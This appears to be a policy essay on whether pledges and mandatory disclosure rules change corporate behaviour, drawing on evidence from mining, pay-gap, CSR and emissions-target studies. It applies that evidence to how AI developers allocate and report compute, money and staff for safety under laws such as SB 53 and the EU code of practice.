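*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened when 1,041 companies' climate targets expired in 2020. About 9% of the companies missed their target, and another 31% stopped reporting on it. The remaining 60% or so met theirs, possibly helped by the pandemic, which cut emissions almost everywhere that year.

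| Pledge | Number | Deadline | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buybacks, 1980s | Yes | No | Patchy data | Estimates from about 40% to 80% delivered |
| Buybacks, 2004 | Yes | No | Quarterly reports | More delivered than before |
| Business Roundtable | No | No | None | No fall in violations relative to peers |
| Responsible investment | No | No | No expulsions before 2020 | No change except at quantitative funds |
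| Bank climate targets | Yes | Yes | Mostly self-reporting | Same lending as other banks |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | Yes | Yes | Little | About 60% met, 31% disappeared |

A numerical target helps outsiders calculate a shortfall, but the banks had numerical targets and behaved like everyone else. A deadline is also of limited use if nobody checks whether it was met. Nearly a third of the companies that Jiang and colleagues traced stopped mentioning their targets. OpenAI's 20% pledge could end the same way in July 2027, when its original four years are up, unless someone asks how much was delivered in total.

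Of the five features, regular outside checking has the best record, though the evidence comes mainly from the 2004 buybacks. Kim and Yoon note that the Principles for Responsible Investment, an initiative without such checking, expelled nobody during the years they studied. It announced its first expulsions in September 2020, a few months after the press reported their findings.

There is less evidence on whether it helps to make a named person responsible. From 2018 the initiative required signatories to have staff who implement their policy and a senior person responsible for it, but Kim and Yoon's data end that year. Authority over the budget probably matters more than the title. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a finding that almost none of the chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable statement had asked their boards to approve it. The team to which OpenAI pledged compute had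 two named leaders, one of them a cofounder, and still couldn't get the chips.

The last feature is a penalty for failing, and hardly any of these pledges had one. Investors sent money to funds that signed, and rating agencies raised banks' scores, before the funds or banks had done anything. Jiang and colleagues found no detectable harm to the share price or press coverage of companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets, although announcing the targets had improved their coverage. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined over 400 companies across ten years and found that share prices rose when a company adopted a new incentive plan for its executives, even if it never put the plan into effect. Adopting a plan also made a company less likely to make other reforms that would have limited the chief executive's control of the board.

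If a company gets the full reward for a pledge on the day it makes it, the pledge gives it no further reason to deliver. In an article from Columbia Business School, Rajgopal asks why anyone should bother with commitments if there is no way to hold people to them. Until there is a way, he hopes customers will hold companies to their pledges, though employees may be the better check on an AI developer.

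None of these studies isolates the effect of a single feature. Companies that intend to keep a commitment are probably more willing to name a number and agree to be checked, so these features may partly reflect good intentions instead of creating them. Separating the two would require imposing a feature on willing and unwilling companies alike, as the 2004 reporting rule did.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

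The bank study covered thousands of loans, but only about ten companies build the most capable AI models. Suppose a researcher knew what share of resources eight of them spent on safety, four with a pledge and four without, and that a company's share typically moved up or down by 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to pledges. The estimated effect of a pledge would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If the usual share were 6%, a pledge would have to nearly double it for the comparison to detect an effect. With so few companies, each also watches the others closely. If one pledges more compute for safety and its rivals match it, the comparison will show no effect even though the pledge worked.

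Fast growth also makes changes in AI developers' resources harder to interpret than changes in bank lending, which moves slowly enough that a 20% fall is easy to interpret. For example, two developers might each start with 800 units of research compute, 40 of them for safety.

| | Research compute afterwards | Safety compute afterwards | Growth in safety compute | Safety share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
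| Made a pledge | 2,400 | 100 | 150% | 4.2% |
| Made no pledge | 1,600 | 80 | 100% | 5% |

The pledge looks like a success when judged by the amount of compute used for safety, but a failure by safety's share of total compute. A researcher would have to choose the measure before seeing the figures, and ideally the pledge would have specified it.

Compute could be easier to measure than responsible investment or clean energy, but AI developers have no equivalent of the European loan register, in which banks must record every loan above a threshold and the borrower's industry. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would serve nearly the same purpose if developers had to file them with a regulator. Without such a register, a company that rents out computing power could confirm roughly how many chips a developer used, but not what for.

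Sorting the jobs by purpose would be the difficult part, because there is no agreed definition of safety spending. Kim and Yoon had the same problem with ESG. The scores from two of the rating agencies they used had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, so they repeated their tests with several agencies' scores. If a developer's safety share rose under both a strict and a loose definition, relabelling would be a less likely explanation.

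Sastry and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by judging each bank on the industries it had named. An evaluator with access to compute logs could do the same for AI developers. For OpenAI's 20% pledge, the evaluator could count the chip-hours that went to aligning superintelligence without deciding what else counts as safety. This method works only for pledges that state a narrow purpose, and it would miss other safety work. It would also give developers a reason to word their next pledge more broadly.

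## Studies of what disclosure rules change

Mandatory disclosure rules apply even to companies that would never have volunteered a pledge, and they often leave out some similar companies. Researchers have used these rules to look for real effects of disclosure, which are changes that having to publish information causes in a company's conduct, beyond its reporting.

### How a reporting rule becomes an experiment

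Many reporting rules cover only companies above a certain size, or only those listed on a stock exchange. A researcher can measure conduct in both groups before and after the rule starts, and subtract one change from the other:

effect of the rule = change at covered companies − change at uncovered companies

Suppose serious injuries fall from 20 to 14 a year at mines that must publish their safety records, and from 20 to 16 at mines that don't have to. The rule's estimated effect is two fewer injuries a year, because injuries fell by six at mines with the rule and by four at mines without it. Looking only at the first group would attribute all six to the rule.

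The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The groups can start from different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Some also repeat the comparison at a size threshold the rule didn't use, where they should find no effect if the original result is real. The method also assumes that the rule doesn't change how uncovered companies behave. If employers just below the threshold copy those just above it, the comparison understates the effect.

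A comparison group matters most when a rule follows a disaster, as safety rules often do. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates fall by 18–80% at other mines in the same state. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily mistake that reaction for the effect of a new law.

### Mine records that were already public

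In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mostly about banks. Any mine owner registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now had to include its safety record in its financial reports. The record includes deaths, proposed fines, and inspectors' citations for serious safety violations. If inspectors order miners out because of imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

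The federal mine inspectorate already published all this on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore test what happens when known facts move into a document that investors read and executives sign. They compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with mines belonging to other owners, using data from 2002 to 2013. (Their working paper became a journal article in 2017.)

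Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines. Injuries that killed or disabled someone, or kept them off work for at least a week, fell by 13%, or about one fewer injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. But coal output per hour worked also fell, by 7.1%. Labour costs came to about an eighth of revenue, so this cost the companies roughly 0.9% of revenue.

Minor citations fell too, which suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on companies because investors would see serious citations. If they had been, they would probably have recorded more violations as minor, since companies don't have to report those. Listed companies also didn't become more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to unlisted owners. Public anger after the explosion is harder to rule out, because listed companies might have felt it more. But listed and unlisted companies had reacted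 alike to a 2006 safety law that covered all mines and also followed a disaster, and their trends before 2010 didn't differ significantly.

This suggests that where AI developers publish a figure can matter as well as the figure itself. An annual report that states the share of resources devoted to safety might have more effect than a blog post with the same figure.

### Britain's pay gap narrowed through men's pay

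Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender gaps in hourly pay and bonuses every year, on their own websites and a government one. An employer that doesn't publish risks an unlimited fine, but the law sets no penalty for a large gap.

Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, used pay data from 2013 to 2021 to compare employers up to 50 staff above or below the threshold. They sorted employers by their size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rule, so an employer couldn't leave the covered group by shrinking. The rule narrowed the pay gap by 19%, or about 50p an hour from an initial £2.60. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, ending up 2.9% lower than at the comparison employers. Women's pay didn't change significantly.

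These figures cover people who stayed with the same employer. When Blundell and colleagues allowed for people joining and leaving, the narrowing was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The average published gap in median pay barely narrowed, staying between 12% and 13% for years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) reports that the gap narrowed between the first and second years of publication only at employers with 250 to 499 staff. The rule may therefore have narrowed gaps mainly at employers close to the threshold, which are the ones Blundell and colleagues studied.

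Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, found that a 2006 law in Denmark reduced the gap by 13%, again mostly because men's wages grew more slowly.

An AI developer could likewise raise the published share of its research devoted to safety just by cutting its other research. That would count as success if the purpose was to slow capability research, but not if it was to increase safety work.

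### India's floor that became a ceiling

India went beyond disclosure and set an amount for companies to spend. Since the financial year that ended in March 2015, a company above any of three thresholds, such as a yearly profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000), must spend at least 2% of its average profit on social causes such as education and health, or explain why it didn't.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined the country's 100 largest companies, which had to disclose their social spending a year before the rule took effect. They found complete figures for 55 profitable ones.

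| Spending before the rule | Companies | Average share of profit | Total, billion rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8%, rising to 1.5% | 14.1, rising to 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7%, falling to 2.2% | 16.4, falling to 13.0 |

The companies below the line increased their spending by 8.5 billion rupees. The ten at or above it cut theirs by 3.4 billion, or about a fifth, which offset 40% of the increase. Those ten had provided more than half of the original total, so a cut of about half would have offset the entire increase.

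This part of the study has no comparison group, because the rule covered every large company. Some of the ten might have cut back anyway after an unusually generous year. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%. The median company had spent about 1%, so if spending were just returning to normal, this group should have cut too. Instead it spent about 0.4 percentage points more. After the rule took effect, many companies also clustered at 2%, which had not been common before.

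Dharmapala and Khanna suggest several reasons why a legal minimum might lead generous companies to give less. A company that gave 4% when others gave nothing stood out. Once everyone gives 2%, it might have to give 8% to stand out as much, and may decide that isn't worth the money. Alternatively, managers may come to treat the legal minimum as normal, or lose some of their own motivation once the law requires what they used to do by choice. The data can't separate these explanations. A minimum safety share for AI developers could have the same effect. A developer that already gave safety 6% of its research compute might see little reason to stay there if the law required 3%, and if it were also the largest developer, total safety compute could fall.

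Dharmapala and Khanna compared listed companies that the rule covered with those it didn't, using a much larger sample. The chance of reporting any social spending rose by 33 percentage points more at covered companies than at the others, but by only about 5 points more among companies with profits below 100 million rupees. Most companies hadn't previously had to report such spending, and the researchers counted missing figures as zero, so some companies that appeared to start spending may only have started reporting it. But spending also rose among companies that had reported figures, by about 15% of the average for companies that spent anything, so the change wasn't only in reporting.

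### What companies publish when nobody names a figure

In August 2020 the SEC told listed companies to describe their "human capital resources", roughly their workforce, wherever this was material to understanding the business. It didn't define the term or require any new metric, arguing that companies differ too much. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the rule left out even simple figures such as staff turnover and workforce costs.

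*Human Capital Disclosures* (Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) covers the annual reports that 2,395 companies filed between 2018 and 2023. The share with "human capital" in a section heading rose from less than 1% before the rule to more than 85% afterwards. The share that gave at least one workforce figure other than total headcount rose from 40% to 72%. Much of that increase came from figures on diversity and staff turnover.

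However, after three years, companies in the same industry still hadn't settled on the same workforce metrics to publish. A private standards board had recommended particular metrics for most of these industries, but for 98% of those metrics, fewer than three-quarters of the relevant companies published the figure. An investor who wanted to compare staff turnover at two competitors would often have found it for only one.

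Companies with poor safety records were less likely to publish health and safety figures, though they were no less likely to publish other kinds. Bourveau and colleagues also interviewed managers and executives at 16 companies. Nearly all of them said that companies choose metrics that fit their story and don't make them look bad. Many were wary of starting to publish a metric, since readers would expect the company to keep publishing it even if the numbers got worse.

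Much of the new text contained little information. In the first 100 filings by large companies, the typical description grew from 84 words to 782, according to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Human Capital Disclosure* (2021) judged that most of this was boilerplate. The research firm Intelligize saw a sincere effort in more than 400 filings but found that few companies gave meaningful numbers even when they had them, according to Law360's *Most Firms Withhold Hard Data In Human Capital Disclosures*.

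This evidence is weaker in one respect than the mining and pay studies, because the rule covered all listed companies at once, and the pandemic and the racial justice protests of 2020 gave those companies other reasons to write about turnover and diversity. Bourveau and colleagues also measured what companies reported, not how they treated their staff, so the study can't show whether conduct changed.

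### Who reacts to a published figure

Of the channels through which disclosure might work, the mining study has the best evidence for investors. When an imminent-danger order appeared only on the inspectorate's website, the owner's share price hardly moved over the next five trading days. Once owners also had to announce these orders themselves, the price fell by an average of 0.7%. Funds that described themselves as socially responsible sold much more heavily than other funds, but on average they held only about 0.3% of a company's shares, too little to explain the fall.

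Investors can also push against the spending a rule is meant to encourage. When the Indian government first announced its spending rule, companies did not yet have the option to explain why they hadn't spent the money. Companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3% of their value relative to those just below it, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Shareholders have a financial reason to dislike mine violations, which lead to fines and closures. But much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people outside the company, and its shareholders might see devoting a larger share of resources to safety mainly as a cost. A developer without listed shares wouldn't face pressure from a daily share price.

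The evidence on customers and the wider public comes mostly from Britain. Employers that published larger pay gaps did worse in surveys of their reputation among women and among workers. Those that had spent more on advertising before the rule, and so presumably cared more about their image, seem to have narrowed their gaps the most. Blundell and colleagues call both findings suggestive, since heavy advertisers differ from other employers in many ways.

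Staff can cite a published figure when they argue with their employer. In Britain, published pay figures may have helped employers more than staff, by giving employers a reason to refuse raises to better-paid men. At an AI developer, a safety researcher asking for more chips would have a stronger case if the company had just reported that safety work's share of its chips was falling.

Some managers learn the figure only because they have to publish it. Before the British rule, a survey of 855 employers found that only a third had ever worked out their gender pay gap. In mining, executives who certified their company's financial reports every quarter began signing off its safety record too. If disclosure rules worked only by informing managers, a confidential report to the board would work as well as a public one. The evidence is mixed. Danish employers had to give their pay figures only to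 their employees, and the gap there still narrowed, but a similar law in Austria had no effect, as Blundell and colleagues note.

The studies provide the least evidence on how disclosure affects regulators. The mine inspectorate learned nothing from the new reports because it had collected every citation itself, and the British regulator had no power to punish a large pay gap. An AI regulator would start out knowing much less about safety resources than the mine inspectorate knew about mines, so the disclosed figures might change what it investigates, even if the public ignored them.

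### Complying without changing much

A company that must publish a particular figure can't give only general statements, but it can try to improve the figure without changing much of what it does. After India's rule took effect, covered companies became less likely than other companies to report any advertising spending. Some may have replaced advertisements with social projects that brought similar publicity. The rule excluded spending in the normal course of business, but the list of eligible activities was very broad, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a school programme is new spending or relabelled marketing. AI developers would have at least as much room to relabel their spending.

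Companies can also shift effort towards whatever the rule measures. This doesn't seem to have happened in mining, where the violations that companies didn't have to report fell along with those they did. But Christensen and colleagues cite a study that found restaurant inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary once customers could see the grades, which improved grades without making kitchens cleaner. If a rule measured only safety compute, a developer could run a few very large automated tests, report that a higher share of its compute went to safety, and lay off its safety researchers.

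There is less evidence that companies avoid a rule altogether. In India, slightly more companies reported profits just below 50 million rupees than just above, but the difference could have been chance. British employers didn't clearly cluster just below 250 staff either. Staying small to escape a reporting duty is expensive for a growing company and would make no sense for a leading AI developer. But a threshold that depended on how a company classified its own work would be much easier to avoid.

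### When disclosure reaches the budget

The two rules with the best evidence of changing companies' conduct both specified exactly what companies had to publish. In mining, government inspectors also produced the underlying numbers. British employers did their own calculations, and some got their bonus figures wrong in the first two years, yet the rule still affected pay. An outside check may therefore matter less when a formula leaves little to judgement. Calculating the share of an AI developer's resources that goes to safety takes a lot of judgement, so that figure would still need an outside check.

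Companies could also afford to improve their figures. Mine owners gave up about 0.9% of revenue, and British employers saved money by slowing men's raises. None of these rules required a company to shrink its main business substantially. Disclosure might lead an AI developer to raise the share of its resources that goes to safety from 5% to 6%, but these studies give no reason to expect a large, permanent cut in capability research.

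The effects in mining and British pay were modest, between 11% and 19%. A change as large as the 13% fall in mine injuries would raise a laboratory's safety compute from 40 units to about 45. If the laboratory's total compute triples in a year and safety compute grows at the same rate, growth alone would add those five units in about six weeks, so a report that gave only the amount of safety compute would hide the effect. India's low spenders came much closer to doubling the share of profit they spent, which suggests that a stated target changes spending more than publication does, though it may also lead high spenders to spend less.

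Disclosure is likely to change only what a company declares when the company chooses the metric, the definition and the period, and when the law punishes a missing statement but nobody reacts to a bad number. A poor performer can then leave out its weakest figure, and readers can't tell it from a good performer that didn't publish the figure. The American rule came closest to meeting these conditions. If a law only required AI developers to describe their safety resources, most would probably add a section with that heading, and some would include a flattering number. Decoupling would then be harder to spot, because the formal structure would look more complete even though the allocation of chips hadn't changed.

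## What AI developers must disclose about safety resources, and what has been proposed

California, New York and the European Union now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, but none requires developers to publish how much compute, money or staff time goes to safety. The two states require developers to describe their safety practices. The EU also expects developers to give the people who manage serious risks enough resources, but it doesn't specify an amount, and the public doesn't see the figures.

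| Rule | In force | Resource figures? | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No, only a description | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No, only a description | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Appropriate" resources, no public figures | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
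| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | No | An auditor the company picks | None |
| US securities law | When a company sells shares to the public | Only if they matter to investors | Accountants and the SEC | Damages, fines, prison for wilful fraud |

### State laws that ask for descriptions

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a frontier safety framework describing their approach to ten topics, such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and internal governance.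 A developer could cover all ten without giving any figures for chips, spending or staff. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53 could still make a resource promise binding, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a framework promised a named team 20% of the company's compute, withholding that compute would break the law. OpenAI made its 20% promise in a blog post, two years before the law existed. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, since a promise of "adequate" resources is much harder to break. A developer can legally remove a number only if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

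The ban on false statements is broader, since it forbids a developer from materially misleading anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in its framework or elsewhere. Inventing a figure in a blog post for the share of resources devoted to safety could therefore be a violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that defined safety compute generously would have a decent defence.

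Only the Attorney General can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 29 minutes in the first half of 2026. The damage to the company's reputation from a lawsuit would probably be worse than the fine.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of the framework. Large developers send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the public can't request these summaries. Developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later see a figure that was withheld from the public.

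The state might learn more from employees than from the documents. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law. A safety researcher whose team lost half its chips probably belongs to that group. An engineer who schedules the chips and can see the whole budget may not, though an older California law protects other employees who report violations. SB 53 would protect a report about a cut to safety compute only if the cut created a serious danger or broke the company's own framework.

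New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require them to report what they spend on safety. Illinois also has a measure on frontier models, SB 315. Even with audits, a state measure of this kind can't reveal much about resourcing unless it requires companies to report chip-hours, money or staff by activity.

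Congress may also override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would displace state law only on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk. If it became law, anyone who wanted to add resource figures to SB 53's disclosure requirements would have to persuade Congress.

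### Appropriate resources in Europe, self-policing in Washington

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. In one measure, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks, and that these resources will be appropriate to the risks. The code lists the resources as staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

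"Appropriate" is as vague as the "sufficient resources" that companies promised in Seoul, but here a regulator can ask what it means. Signatories send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office, which can also demand further documents. It could ask a developer for a year of compute logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the safety budget. If it found the budget inadequate, a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.4 billion for a company with annual revenue of $46 billion, Anthropic's pace in the second quarter of 2026. The public would mostly see summaries, so outsiders would have to rely on the AI Office to request the details.

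American policy relies more on the companies. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that companies should have under the accord: controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord sets no size or budget for the internal team. It carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

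In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, objects to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, a statement nobody can prove false. They use "will" only at the end, where they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

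Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful. It argues that because the commitment is public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break it. That seems plausible for a company that claims to have an auditor and has none. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "empower" its internal team, because a team of five with a small budget might count as empowered. Companies can also pick any auditor, and the auditor doesn't need a government licence. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage, but an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to overlook the internal team's small budget.

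### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Securities law has stronger penalties than any of these rules. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, and a wilful one is a crime. But the law protects investors, so a company has to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Accounting rules require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. Since 2024 they have also required listed companies to report significant expenses that their top decision-maker regularly sees for each part of the business. A company might therefore have to publish its safety spending if its chief executive regularly received that total, but not if the chief executive never asked for it.

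Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus reveals little about the resources it devotes to safety. Downing divides Anthropic's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety. The chips that safety researchers use presumably fall under research and development, and the classifiers that screen conversations under serving customers. All of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of chips, and the company doesn't explain how it divides them among training, research and customers.

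The filing reports $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. This total covers every use, including $2.38 billion for serving customers and up to $640 million for free users. Excluding those two amounts, Downing estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic had reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety, and 6% of $5.93 billion is $356 million. Applying 6% to the full total would give $537 million, but that would include the cost of serving customers and free users.

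Even $356 million may be far too high, because internal use includes employees outside research who use Claude for their own work. If they accounted for a quarter of the $5.93 billion, 6% of the rest would be $267 million, half of the first estimate. The 6% also describes one week in mid-July, after the half-year had ended. The share of spending may differ from the share of compute, since Anthropic pays more per unit for capacity it buys at short notice. None of these sums includes salaries.

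A lawyer could argue either way about whether investors would consider a sum between $267 million and $356 million important. That sum is about 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year, but 39–51% of the $693 million operating loss reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did disclose in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. A safety blog post is likely to overstate that willingness. Readers would have more reason to trust a figure that appeared in both, under the same definition.

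Investors who saw the figure could do little except buy or sell shares. According to the prospectus, Anthropic will issue its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will generally elect the majority of the board. The trustees don't need a published figure, because the directors they elect can ask for an internal one.

### Logging every chip-hour

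In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that developers publish the breakdown missing from the prospectus. They mainly want to verify a slowdown in capability research, but the same records would show much of what happens to safety compute.

A company would first log all its computing jobs. For a research job, the log would link to any jobs or AI agents it started and to the agent that started it. One researcher's request can lead an agent to launch hundreds of experiments, and these links would let a reviewer trace each experiment back to its purpose. For a job that serves a customer, the log would note whether the results later feed into training. For a monitoring job, it would identify the work being monitored, so a reader could distinguish screening of customers from screening of the company's own capability research. The log would exclude transcripts from customers whose contracts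 forbid the company to keep their data.

Next, the company would classify the jobs, applying Dean and Larsen's strict rule for dual-purpose work, and estimate how much hardware sat idle, including spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use.

The company would then publish the breakdown, along with its method, the ratios used to convert between kinds of chip, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing this in the company's SB 53 framework at first and moving it as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with real liability. They expect liability to work partly inside the company, because a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure will want staff to check it.

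Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, which could, for example, run capability research on someone else's chips or classify it as something else. They believe further measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough to verify a cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. It couldn't verify a safety share of 4%, because the error would be larger than the share.

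That 4% is the figure in their sample report, in which the categories add up to 100% of a company's compute:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research without significant capability effects | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If non-capability research is counted as safety, then safety gets 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of research compute, since research takes 68% of the total (4 ÷ 68 = 0.059). Adding the classifiers raises safety's share to 8% of all compute. A company could also divide that 8% by the 68% for research and report 11.8%, but this would be wrong because classifiers that screen customers aren't research. The company's use of compute is the same in every case, yet the largest figure is almost three times the smallest.

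None of them is quite the safety share, either. Research without capability effects could include a study of how AI affects jobs, which most definitions wouldn't count as safety. And safety research that also makes models more capable is counted in the 64%. The sample's 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6% only by coincidence, because the sample is invented and Anthropic counted dual-purpose work more generously.

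The choice of total also affects how large a change looks. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capability work falls to 20% of all compute, while non-capability research nearly triples, from 4% to 11%. As a share of research compute, non-capability research rises about sixfold, from 5.9% to 35%, mainly because capability research has shrunk so much.

### Who should see the figures

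Developers object that such a report would reveal trade secrets. Part of that objection disappears when a company goes public. Anyone can work out from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers took about 27% of its computing costs, a figure that is probably more useful to a rival than the size of Anthropic's safety team. The objection is stronger for the logs, which contain code, data and customers' identities. Dean and Larsen would show the logs to the auditor and publish only the totals and some project descriptions.

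Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of sensitive figures, such as the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to people. They suggest that governments might publish only industry-wide averages. Confidentiality might persuade more companies to take part, but an average can hide the change that outsiders want to see. If five developers of equal size each spend 6% of their research compute on safety and one halves its share, the average falls to 5.4%. Readers couldn't tell from that figure whether one company had made a large cut or all five had made small ones.

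*Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, a forum post, proposes requiring companies to publish their compute spending every day. It acknowledges that companies would be tempted to disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products, and it relies on severe penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud. Daily figures would reveal a sudden training run, but unless they were broken down by purpose, they would not show how much was spent on safety.

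Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous releases. In the paper's summary, the company asks for regular risk reports, published reviews by independent evaluators and fines tied to worldwide revenue, but not for figures on safety spending. For security, it suggests that developers describe their programmes publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. The same arrangement would suit figures on safety spending well.

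### A minimum share for safety

A reporting rule lets the company decide how much to devote to safety, but some proposals specify a share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) called on big technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposed 25% once models reach a set level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also arrives at about 25%, but of all compute, and adds a rule that at least 70% of compute must serve outside customers.

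Dean and Larsen's sample company uses 68 of every 100 units of compute for research, so a quarter of all its compute (25 units) is more than a third of its research compute (22.7 units). Bengio and colleagues were writing about budgets, but if their one-third were applied to compute alone and the extra units came from capability research, that research would fall from 64 units to about 45. The AI Futures Project's two minimums together would leave capability research with at most 5 units, a fall of at least 92%. The project's proposal is a plan for slowing AI development, and more money for safety is only part of it.

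Requiring a minimum share of research compute for safety also has a loophole. The sample company could reach one third by cutting capability research from 64 units to 8 and leaving safety at 4. That would please people who mainly want slower progress, but it would give safety researchers no more compute. A minimum share of all compute avoids this, though it is easier to meet if monitoring counts as safety, because monitoring grows with the number of customers and agents.

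The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since companies know much more about their work and most of it is a mixture of the two. It proposes making companies publish any work they count towards the required minimum of safety research, so that the regulator doesn't have to make this distinction. For example, an experiment might cost 10 units of value and give a company an advantage worth 15. If the company must publish the code and results, rivals can copy them and the advantage may shrink to 3, so the company no longer has a reason to pass the experiment off as safety research. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

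Requiring publication would also hinder safety research. A company that must publish everything won't let its safety researchers use the code and methods behind its best models, so they may study models that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask an auditor for more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure no gain in capability stayed secret. I think this is more promising than arguing over how to label every project, but a busy auditor would still face many of the same arguments in requests for exceptions.

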